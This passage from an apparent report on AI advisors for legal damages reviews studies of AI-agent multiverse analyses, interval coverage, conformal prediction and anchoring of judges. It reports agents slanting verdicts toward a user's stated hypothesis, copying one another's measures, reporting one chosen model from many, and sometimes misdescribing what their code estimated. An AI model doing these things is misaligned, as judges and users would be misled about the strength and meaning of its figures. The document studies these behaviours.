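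After the agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42% of them changed a measure, but the spread stayed almost the same. Then the researchers showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that used the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, largely through copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. When an advisor consults several copies of itself and reports their consensus, they may agree largely because they imitated one another.

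### Running every defensible combination

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the choices where analysts could differ, discards the options that nobody could defend, and runs every combination of the rest. The number of combinations grows so fast that few human teams could do this thoroughly. Gao and Xiao built a system of agents that does it for a median cost of $56 per published paper.

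One agent reads the data and the original code and lists the options for the analysis, between 138 and 266 for each paper. A second agent rejects invalid options and decides how to test for statistical significance. A third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. The researchers applied the system to ten papers from a management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates. For one paper, all 216 combinations gave a positive effect, which strengthens the original claim. But the typical effect was half the published size when the agents dropped control variables that the policy might have changed. For another paper, 78% of the 108 informative combinations had the opposite sign to the published result.

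*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, has one agent fix the list of combinations before any agent estimates an alternative. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the treatment's effect. Under these rules, Harvey would have had to list his truck-price equations in advance, both with and without the crisis terms, and report both results.

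A multiverse analysis shows which figures are possible, but the share of combinations that give a figure is not the probability that it is correct. If an agent lists four versions of a doubtful assumption and one version of a sound one, the doubtful assumption fills 80% of the table. If an advisor turned such a count into an "80% range", the range would describe only the advisor's own list of assumptions.

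### Estimates and verdicts

An agent may lean towards whatever the user seems to believe. Two studies tested this with survey data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and got different results.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral request, then repeated the runs after telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduced support. In response, Claude Code tended to add countries and simplify its models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and made its models more elaborate. Each agent's average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but increases this small could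 be due to chance.

The researchers separate an agent's estimates from its verdict. A single run may produce 50 estimates, some negative and most close to zero, and the agent must then give a verdict on whether they support the hypothesis. In a third set of runs, the researchers told the agents to select the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates stayed much the same, but its supportive verdicts rose from 2 runs in 20 to 18. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

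Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump in Claude Code's verdicts of support to missing decision rules. With the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and statistically significant. With the instruction to select, only 8 did. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's figures imply that at least six of those eight runs also ended in a verdict of support, so writing a rule in advance helps only if someone checks that the agent applied it.

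In the other study, a belief alone did change the estimates. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave some agents a belief in favour of immigration and others a belief against it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of public support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same question. The gap between the agents shrank to 0.8 points when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real link to support.

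The design of the tasks may explain much of the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run and compared one belief with no belief. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs. Each of their agents fitted 100 models over ten rounds, then picked one to report. The groups' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged over the next nine, and diverged further when the agents made their final choice. An advisor that tries many models and reports one figure works more like Miao's agents. Checking the finished report may not reveal the problem, since 86% of the reports passed an AI review, and a majority of human experts found no major error in 31 of 40 sampled reports.

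### Answering the wrong question

An agent can also estimate the wrong quantity. Suppose an official wants to give places on a training course to the people who would earn least without it. The estimand is the average of Y(0), earnings without the course, among people with the same characteristics. In past records of similar people, half took the course and now earn $30,000, while the other half did not and earn $20,000. A model fitted to all the records predicts $25,000. If the two halves were otherwise alike, the right answer is $20,000, which the agent can get by fitting the model only to people who did not take the course.

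Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 models would notice this. The models wrote code for predictions in child welfare, healthcare and employment, with seven levels of guidance. Six of the models were older, and five were available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This table gives the share of responses whose code aimed at the right quantity:

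| Models and guidance | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, plain description of the decision | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, plain description of the decision | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| All models, full statistical instructions | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The plain description covered how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but not what to estimate. It was still enough for the newer models. The models may have done better on the employment data because of their training, since economists have used that dataset for decades to teach this problem.

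The explanations often did not match the code. Without guidance, the newer models described the problem but failed to fix it in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Many of these responses, including 63 of the 86 in child welfare, included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. False claims to have estimated the right quantity and misdescriptions of the code were rare in newer models, appearing in 1.1% of responses without guidance and 0.15% with a plain description. Older models made these misstatements in 8.1% of responses to the plain descriptions.

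Zhang and Coston graded the code without running it, so their results do not show how far off the figures would have been. In the healthcare data, only about 0.9% of patients had received the intervention, so including them would barely change the average prediction. The error matters more where many people received the treatment, as in the example above.

Even correct code relies on the assumption that treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise alike. When the request told models to learn only from untreated cases, 21% of the newer models' correct responses named such an assumption, compared with 2% of the older models'. A user who sees only the figure and the explanation would usually not learn that the figure depends on an assumption.

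### Forks that a checklist misses

An advisor can list an analytic choice for decision makers only if it has identified that choice. The simplest method is to use a fixed checklist of common choices, such as the sample, the control variables and the type of regression. Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in their referee analyses into 21 categories. According to Balaji and colleagues, 33% of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of these categories.

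ForkSCOPE, a system built by Balaji and colleagues, uses a language model to extract each decision from the code of finished analyses and merge different descriptions of the same action. It treats two actions as rival options at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in a single analysis. The system found 317 forks in 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, and repeated runs on the same input found between 281 and 317. Most forks were rare. Only 17 were both common and contested, including how to treat players whose skin tone raters had called medium.

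Those 17 forks would make a poor menu, because they predicted only 3% of the variation in the size of the estimated effect and 26% of the variation in the verdict. For trading volume, a single fork explained 95%. One likely reason for the difference is that Bertran and colleagues had fixed the estimand, whereas the choice between dollars and shares is a choice of what to measure. An advisor may therefore find its most useful menu items by asking what the user's words could mean. Once that is settled, many small technical choices may remain, and a range would describe their effect better than a short menu could.

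Miao and colleagues look for choices that lead to different answers by giving agents opposing beliefs and recording every model they try, including the ones they discard. This method finds analyses that a neutral agent would seldom try. Using models from several vendors also helps. When Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat their ten multiverse analyses, it never proposed a particular adjustment for existing trends. Without that adjustment, 46% of the combinations supported the paper's conclusion, compared with 10% in the original analysis.

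### What one run's figure leaves out

On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed review. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, which reflects only sampling error. Collecting the analyses cost about $100.

The researchers also propose an "m-value" to show how unusual a reported figure is among the alternatives. It is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2% of analyses give the reported figure or a lower one, the m-value is 0.04. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents tried, so a low value is a reason to ask about the choices behind a figure but does not prove it wrong.

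All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents reported a statistically significant change in trading volume, but they disagreed about whether it had risen or fallen. A user who saw only one report would have had no statistical reason to doubt the direction. The user could have discovered the disagreement by asking whether "volume" meant dollars or shares, but would first have needed to know that the agent had made that choice.

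## How often language models' ranges contain the true value

Most people who consult an AI advisor will ask once and rely on the range it gives. Researchers can check such ranges by asking questions whose answers they already know. In published tests, the share of ranges that contain the true value (called coverage) is usually far below the stated probability, even for models released in 2026.

### Scoring a range

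A useful test has to reward narrow ranges as well as coverage, because coverage alone is easy to game. An advisor could reach 95% coverage by answering "between zero and a trillion dollars" to 95 of every 100 questions and "exactly one dollar" to the other five.

The interval score does both. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the true value falls outside the range

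Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range costs 20. If the true value is 100, two forecasters might score as follows:

| 90% range | Width | Charge for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 95 | 5 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 105 |
| 60 to 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The second range scores better although it is twelve times as wide. If the true value had been 94, the first would have scored 5 and the second still 60, so only an average over many questions shows which forecaster is better.

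The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the range they believe. Raising the lower limit of a 90% range by $1 reduces the penalty for width by $1 but adds $20 to the penalty for missing whenever the true value lies below the limit. These effects balance on average when the chance of that is 1 in 20, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting a range that they believe leaves a 5% chance on each side. Developers can use the same property to train models.

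### Coverage in four studies

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The questions ask for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13).

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data so that models could not recall a published figure.

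The other two studies are closer to an advisor's task because they concern effects. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave AI agents simulated data with a story about what caused what, and asked how large certain effects were. The researchers knew the true effects because they had built the simulations. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to forecast how much a planned change, such as a larger training budget, would improve a machine-learning system. Researchers can observe both outcomes in this case because they can run the computer experiment with and without the change.

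| Study | Models | Stated probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Leban and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |
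| Ning and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 49% to 51% |

The rows don't show whether models are improving, because the questions differ in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra had to analyse noisy data, while GPT-4o mini only had to guess a power of ten.

### Ranges that ignore the stated probability

On FermiEval, asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its ranges contained the true value. Its 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64% of the time.

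Epstein and colleagues call their explanation a perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has a reasonable spread of beliefs about the answer, but that each answer draws on only one slice of that spread and treats it as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the belief, a 99% range covers about 64% of the belief (0.99 × 65%), and a 90% range covers about 59% (0.90 × 65%). In this case, coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever probability the user requests.

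One experiment supports the idea that GPT-4o mini's stated ranges understate its uncertainty. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the researchers built new ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the 90%, 95% and 99% ranges. The interval score improved for the 95% and 99% ranges but got worse for the 90% ranges, where the extra width outweighed the gain in coverage.

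If each answer draws on a different part of the model's beliefs, asking the same question many times should help. For a 90% range, the user would take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the model's full beliefs under their assumptions. Repeated asking can't help when those beliefs are wrong. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, the models' median estimate on American health questions was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

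### Model size, extra reasoning and web search

Larger models did better in the study by Hobor and colleagues, but even Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained the true value only 42.6% of the time. The figure for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was 9.5%. The typical error was about 23% of the true value for Opus and about 90% for Haiku.

Nine of the eleven models could be run at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort made their ranges somewhat wider but had no consistent effect on accuracy or coverage. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, as its typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, with little further gain at high.

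Dropping unanswered questions from a test can make a model look better than it is and distort comparisons between effort levels. DeepSeek-Reasoner had a typical error of 6% at low effort and 24% at high effort. But at low effort it ran out of its reasoning allowance and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions, and the ones it did answer tended to be easier.

Hobor and colleagues also gave four models access to web search in a smaller experiment with 25 questions from each of four datasets. Estimates made with search were closer to the truth than those made without it only 40% of the time. Search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, but the difference could be due to chance. Search may have increased errors by pulling estimates toward loosely related figures found online. The questions were also poorly suited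 to search, because the researchers had chosen statistics that nobody had published in the form the questions asked for. An advisor that looks up a published wage table for a damages case might do better.

### Whether wider ranges mark weaker estimates

Even if ranges are too narrow overall, their relative widths could be informative. Suppose an advisor gives a judge estimates of lost wages, with a range of 10% either way, and lost business profits, with a range of 40% either way. The judge will rely more on the wages estimate, which makes sense only if the advisor's wider ranges tend to go with larger errors.

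*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, on 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies within a certain range. The models gave a full probability distribution for each statistic. A model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on the health questions, but not reliably on the other two subjects. Changing the instructions, the reasoning effort or the method of asking for the distribution made little difference.

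To judge accuracy, Renda and colleagues compared each estimate with one made from a few randomly chosen records. The models' estimates were worth about five records. This table shows how often o4-mini came closer to the truth than the records did:

| Subject | Against 5 records | Against 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

The finance result probably stays the same because a few huge companies distort any small sample. For the other subjects, an advisor with even a modest set of real records should use them instead of its general knowledge. It can also combine the two. Estimates that updated o4-mini's distribution with the records beat estimates from the records alone in 50% to 82% of cases.

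### Newer models analysing data

Most damages questions come with records to analyse, so the results of Leban and colleagues are the most relevant to an AI advisor. In their study, the agents' 95% ranges contained the true value 79% of the time when the data recorded the important variables accurately, but only 29% of the time when the agents had to work with the noisiest measurements. Of the twelve models, GLM 5.3 gave ranges that contained the true value most often, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B gave ranges that did so least often.

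Leban and colleagues sorted the ranges that missed the true value into two main kinds. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was acceptably close to the truth but the range was too narrow, and the typical range would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value. In another 27%, the estimate itself was too far off, and the typical range would have had to be about seven times as wide.

Some poor estimates counted as acceptable because the researchers divided each error by one plus the size of the true effect, which makes errors on small effects look minor. In one task the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013, and described the effect as essentially null. This counted as an acceptable estimate with a narrow range, but a decision maker would have concluded there was no effect. All eight leading models missed the true value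 on every run of that task.

Some of the larger errors arose where the agent had to choose between methods of analysis. In another task the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three runs. Almost everyone at one end of the population had received the treatment and almost nobody at the other end had. The data therefore offered few direct comparisons, and the estimate depended on the type of equation the agent used to fill the gap. A range calculated from one equation leaves out the uncertainty about which equation to use, as in the analyses of immigration data by Miao and colleagues.

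Widening ranges helps only if the extra width covers true values that the narrower ranges missed. When Ning and colleagues showed DeepSeek V4 Pro written explanations of why each planned change should work, its 80% ranges became 21% wider but contained the true value 49.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% without the explanations.

### Widening ranges with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a forecaster's past errors to widen its new ranges. It works with any forecaster, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an advisor has given 80% ranges for the yearly pay of nine workers, and payroll records then show the true figures.

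1. For each worker, measure how far the true pay lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer limit as a negative number. In thousands of dollars, the sorted results might be −3, −2, −1, 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20. Only three of the nine ranges contained the true pay.
2. Add one to the number of workers and multiply by the intended coverage, rounding up if necessary. Here that gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth number in the sorted list is 12.
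3. Move both limits of each new range outwards by that amount. A range of $48,000 to $56,000 becomes $36,000 to $68,000.

The method works because, if a tenth worker resembles the other nine, their error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it will be no larger than 12 in eight cases out of ten. Statisticians call the required resemblance exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have come anywhere among the scored ones.

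The rule in step 2 needs at least 19 scored cases for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range. With fewer cases, the position it selects is past the end of the list, so the only range it can guarantee is infinitely wide.

On FermiEval, conformal prediction brought coverage close to the intended level for all three models. It also lowered the average interval score by about a quarter for 90% ranges and by more than half for 99% ranges, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

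Hobor and colleagues used a version that measures each error as a multiple of the range's width, which suits questions whose answers differ greatly in size. Coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject, but the ranges became very wide, at four to ten times their original width. The researchers describe this as widening by a factor of two to five, but their formula adds two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate. For an estimate of 30%, a range of 28% to 32% would become 22% to 38% at four times the width and 10% to 50% at ten times.

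Widening a range does not improve the estimate in the middle. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of models' forecasting ranges, makes a related distinction between correcting a model's ranges afterwards and the model's own ability to produce good ones. A lawyer who asks a chatbot directly gets the uncorrected range.

The guarantee also applies only on average. If four-fifths of the cases are office workers and the rest are warehouse workers, coverage could be 80% overall but 90% for office workers and 40% for warehouse workers. Lei and Candès (2020) point out in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every type of person unless its ranges are too wide to be useful.

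Coverage can also fall when conditions change. In an example from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the coverage of 90% ranges fell far below 90% for a long period as the data drifted. Weighting the past cases suitably kept coverage near 90%. An advisor that had estimated the size of its errors from interest-rate forecasts made in the 2010s would have had this problem in 2022.

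### Ranges for outcomes that nobody observes

Conformal prediction needs known true values, but the true value of a counterfactual is never observed. For the injured warehouse worker, the advisor can only test its ranges on other people, such as uninjured workers whose earnings are on record.

Uninjured workers may differ from injured ones. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) describes the general problem. Past records reflect how people came to receive a treatment, and asking about a different treatment changes that pattern. The new case then no longer resembles the past cases used to check the ranges, so the guarantee that the ranges contain the true value at the stated rate can fail.

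Lei and Candès show how to correct for differences that appear in the records. Suppose warehouse workers make up 20% of the uninjured group but 60% of the injured group. Each warehouse worker's error should then count three times, and everyone else's should count half because their share falls from 80% to 40%. The advisor applies the conformal method to the weighted errors to get a range for earnings without the injury, then subtracts what the injured worker actually earned to get a range for the loss.

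In a randomised experiment where everybody follows their assignment, the researchers know each person's chance of treatment, so they know the right weights and the average coverage is guaranteed. Without randomisation, Lei and Candès must assume that no unrecorded factor affects both whether a person receives the treatment and their outcome. The advisor must also accurately estimate either the weights or the spread of outcomes.

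For injuries, the assumption about unrecorded factors is easy to doubt, because workers who hurry may be more likely both to have an accident and to be promoted, and payroll data don't record who hurries. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) extends conformal methods to such cases by assuming a limit on how much the unrecorded factors matter. A looser limit gives a wider range, and the data can't show which limit is right. This is Manski's identification problem again, and the limit could be a row in an assumption menu.

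Cartel cases offer even fewer comparisons. In the truck case, an advisor could test its price ranges on years without collusion, but the data ran from 1995 to 2017 and included only eight full years outside the cartel. A 90% conformal range needs at least nine scored cases. The many sales within a year are not separate tests, because they share the same exchange rate and state of demand. The years outside the cartel also may not resemble the late 1990s, when the pound rose unusually strongly.

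Leban and colleagues could score every range because they had simulated the data, and they gave the agents stories that described what caused what. In court, the parties dispute the causes. A model whose ranges are too narrow when it is given the causes is unlikely to do better when it must also account for uncertainty about them, but nobody can measure how much its coverage falls.

The data could not answer some of the simulated questions, and the correct response was to decline. In one story, a subsidy encouraged farmers to irrigate, and an unrecorded property of the soil affected both irrigation and erosion. The data could at most show how irrigation affected erosion on farms where the subsidy changed the decision to irrigate, not the average effect across all farms. At least seven of the twelve models failed all three runs by treating the average effect as knowable. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini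 3.1 Pro recognised the problem every time.

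## How a single figure pulls judges and jurors towards it

A model that should have declined to estimate an effect may still give a figure, and a judge who reads it may then award more or less because of it. Psychologists call this anchoring and have studied it since the 1970s, often with judges, lawyers and jurors. The figures in their experiments came from dice, television programmes and opposing lawyers, so the results apply to an AI advisor only if its figures influence people in the same way.

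### The standard experiment

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of UN member countries were African. Participants first watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. They then gave their own estimates, which were closer to whichever number the wheel had shown. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews this experiment and later ones in which legal professionals set prison sentences.

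*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports four studies of legal professionals. Two used the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file, the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the demand was a random number. Participants judged whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Their sentences ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation, and were higher on average after the nine-month demand.

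Some participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so in the next study junior lawyers produced it themselves by rolling dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a demand of three or nine months. Although 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, those with the higher demand gave longer sentences. In another study the number came from a journalist, who asked some judges whether the sentence in a rape case would be above or below one year, and others whether it would be above or below three. In the fourth study, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand.

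According to Englich, the experienced judges in these studies were as strongly influenced as the junior lawyers and felt more certain of their decisions.

Before choosing a sentence, participants in these studies were asked to compare the number with the sentence they thought was right. Real courts don't require that comparison. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that the effect could disappear without it in an earlier experiment, and that another study found no effect from clearly irrelevant numbers. But a judge deciding whether to adopt an advisor's figure is likely to make the comparison without being asked.

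### Judges setting damages

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested more than 600 trial judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. In two of their experiments, judges set damages for pain and suffering.

In the first, a delivery driver had injured a software programmer, who still had a stiff neck, headaches and a numb hand four years later. Some of the judges also read a reminder of the legal maximum for such awards. In the second, a teacher had lost his right arm. He mentioned in court that a television programme had shown a similar victim receiving a certain sum, and the judge ruled the remark irrelevant.

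| Judges | Figure mentioned | Median award without the figure | Median award with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 in Canada | Maximum of about $332,000 to $367,000 | $57,500 | $85,000 |
| 58 newly elected in New York | Maximum of $750,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 71 in Ohio | $150,000 on television | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| 70 in Ohio | $10 million on television | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

The maximum raised awards in New York but didn't limit any, because no judge there wanted to award more than $750,000. The Canadian judges already knew that a maximum existed and roughly how large it was, so they learned little from the reminder.

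Some judges may still have drawn a conclusion from the mention of the maximum. Most of the Canadian effect came from the version in which the defendant mentioned it, where the median award rose from $45,000 to $100,000. A defendant who brings up the limit may seem to fear a large award. When the plaintiff mentioned it, the median rose only from $87,500 to $97,500. Different groups of judges saw the two versions in different years, which may also explain part of the gap.

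The effect of the $10 million figure is less certain than the table suggests. The increase in the median was statistically significant, but two other tests found no clear difference. The $150,000 figure had a significant effect in both main analyses.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers used a number that the judges had rejected. Federal magistrate judges considered a motion to dismiss a case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all denied it, since the plaintiff was badly injured. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion.

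Anchoring is harder to measure in real cases, because people with worse injuries ask for more money. Clerical mistakes avoid this problem, because an error in calculating a recommended sentence has nothing to do with the crime. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges whose sentences followed such errors. They also cite an analysis of videotaped deliberations by real juries, which concluded that the danger from lawyers' demands had been overstated. Real jurors seemed more sceptical of plaintiffs' demands than volunteers acting as jurors.

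### The average effect

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They measured the effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, d was 0.58. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a high anchor gave a higher answer than about 72% of those who saw none. In studies without such a control group, d was 0.91, probably because they compared high anchors with low ones, which pull in opposite directions.

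These averages may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. They also found preliminary evidence that the effect depends on legal expertise and on whether the anchor is relevant to the case.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger meta-analysis, covers 2,601 effects from many fields and reports an average of 0.825 on a similar scale. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias. But sampling error does not explain about 94% of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. Effects were smaller or absent for random numbers, for numbers that people happened to see, and for numbers measuring something else, such as a weight shown before a question about price. Effects were also smaller in studies with incentives for accuracy or attempts to correct the bias.

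A damages estimate from an AI advisor has none of the features that weaken an anchor, because it is in the right units, it is an estimate of the amount the judge has to decide, and the judge has a reason to take it seriously.

### Failed replications and competing explanations

Some of the more surprising findings about anchoring have not replicated. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists two large studies that tested whether numbers flashed too briefly to notice can shift estimates, and neither found an effect. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* covers numbers that are visible but are not part of the question. The original study found an effect of 0.30, but a large replication found 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

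Selective accessibility, the theory behind the fourth sentencing study, has also lost support. It holds that when people ask themselves whether nine months is right, they think of facts that would justify nine months, and these facts then influence their final answer. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, looked for the pattern this theory predicts in five experiments and did not find it. A more recent paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, rejects an older theory that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon.

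The basic effect holds up despite these failures. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that when many laboratories repeated the standard experiment, they found effects two to three times as large as the original ones. But researchers have not agreed on why the effect occurs, so a remedy based on one theory still needs its own test.

Rachlinski and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the anchor changes how people use the scale but not how they perceive what they are judging. In the experiments behind this idea, people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower figures for the weight of a giraffe in pounds. Their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. A judge may likewise have a stable sense of how bad an injury is but no stable way of converting that sense into dollars.

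The units of a figure may also matter. In one experiment, a lawyer asked for $10 an hour, $7,300 a month or a lump sum of $175,000 for two years of pain. The three requests come to almost the same total, but the hourly rate and the lump sum produced higher awards than the monthly rate. An advisor could therefore influence an award by choosing whether to present a yearly loss or a total, even if both are correct.

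Most of these experiments concern pain or punishment, for which no records give a correct amount. For lost wages, a judge can reason from payslips, which may weaken an anchor. A cartel overcharge is harder to check, because the judge can see the invoices but can't run the regression used to estimate the overcharge.

### Adding a second number

In a randomised experiment with mock jurors, answering a very high demand with a much lower figure did not work well. The jurors watched a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff demanded either $250,000 or $5 million for non-economic harm. The defendant ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or suggested $50,000 if the jurors awarded anything. The defendant's choice made some difference against the lower demand, but none of the three responses worked well against $5 million. The high demand made jurors slightly less likely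 to find the defendant liable, but it raised awards by more than enough to make up for this. The experiment did not find that naming a figure hurt the defendant by looking like an admission of fault, as defence lawyers often fear.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the effect of two opposing numbers in more detail. They gave 475 German law students a file on a man who had killed another man with a bottle in a bar, along with sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defence. All figures are in months.

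| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89 | 88 | 14 and 21 |
| 153 | 75 | 103 | 103 | 27 and 26 |
| 153 | 27 | 85 | 86 | 31 and 28 |

The order of the demands made no difference, which counts against an earlier suggestion that defendants are at a disadvantage because the prosecution speaks first. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the average sentence, and each month off the defence's demand shortened it by about 0.37 months.

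The first and last rows have the same midpoint, 90 months, and nearly the same average sentence, but the sentences in the last row varied far more. The researchers conclude that some students followed the higher number and others the lower, rather than averaging the two. A second number can therefore correct the average across many cases while making each result depend more on who decides the case.

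*Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (Diamond and Casper, 1992) used a dispute much closer to the ones an AI advisor would face. In the study, 1,022 people called for jury service in Illinois watched a videotaped price-fixing trial. The plaintiff's expert estimated the loss at $490,000, and the defence's expert estimated it at $35,000. One expert used a regression to estimate what prices would have been without the price-fixing agreement, and the other compared the plaintiff with similar firms in competitive markets. The plaintiff's expert presented the regression to half of the jurors, and the defence's expert presented it to the other half.

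The jurors thought the statistical expert was more knowledgeable but less clear, and neither method was significantly more persuasive overall. This suggests that jurors do not automatically favor a technical-looking estimate when they also hear a plainer one. All the jurors heard two experts, so the experiment can't show how far they would have followed only one.

### Adding context or a warning

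A number might do less harm if people had a better sense of what it means. Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, asked 154 students to award damages for pain and suffering after reading about a personal injury case. Most first said whether the award should be above or below $50,000 or $1.5 million. The researchers described the number either as typical income, over one year or a lifetime, or as the cost of renovating the courtroom. The average awards were:

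| Description of the number | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | $78,000 | $552,000 |
| Courtroom renovations | $80,000 | $351,000 |

The raw difference between $552,000 and $351,000 could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for the students' views of the parties and other factors, the size of the number mattered significantly more when it described income.

Hans and colleagues conclude that courts can help jurors by giving them meaningful numbers. The risk is that income doesn't measure pain, and both income figures were equally true, yet jurors told only the lifetime figure would have awarded about seven times as much as jurors told only the annual one. An AI advisor may similarly give a poor estimate more influence by attaching a plausible explanation to it.

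In the Ohio experiment, Rachlinski and colleagues tried to give half of the judges a better sense of scale by describing three awards that appeal courts had upheld: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for an amputated leg and severe back pain, and $11 million for paralysis with brain damage. Among these judges, the median award was $1 million whether or not they had seen the $10 million television figure. But the three awards did not remove the effect of the $150,000 figure, and they acted as anchors themselves, raising the median by $250,000 among judges who had seen no television figure.

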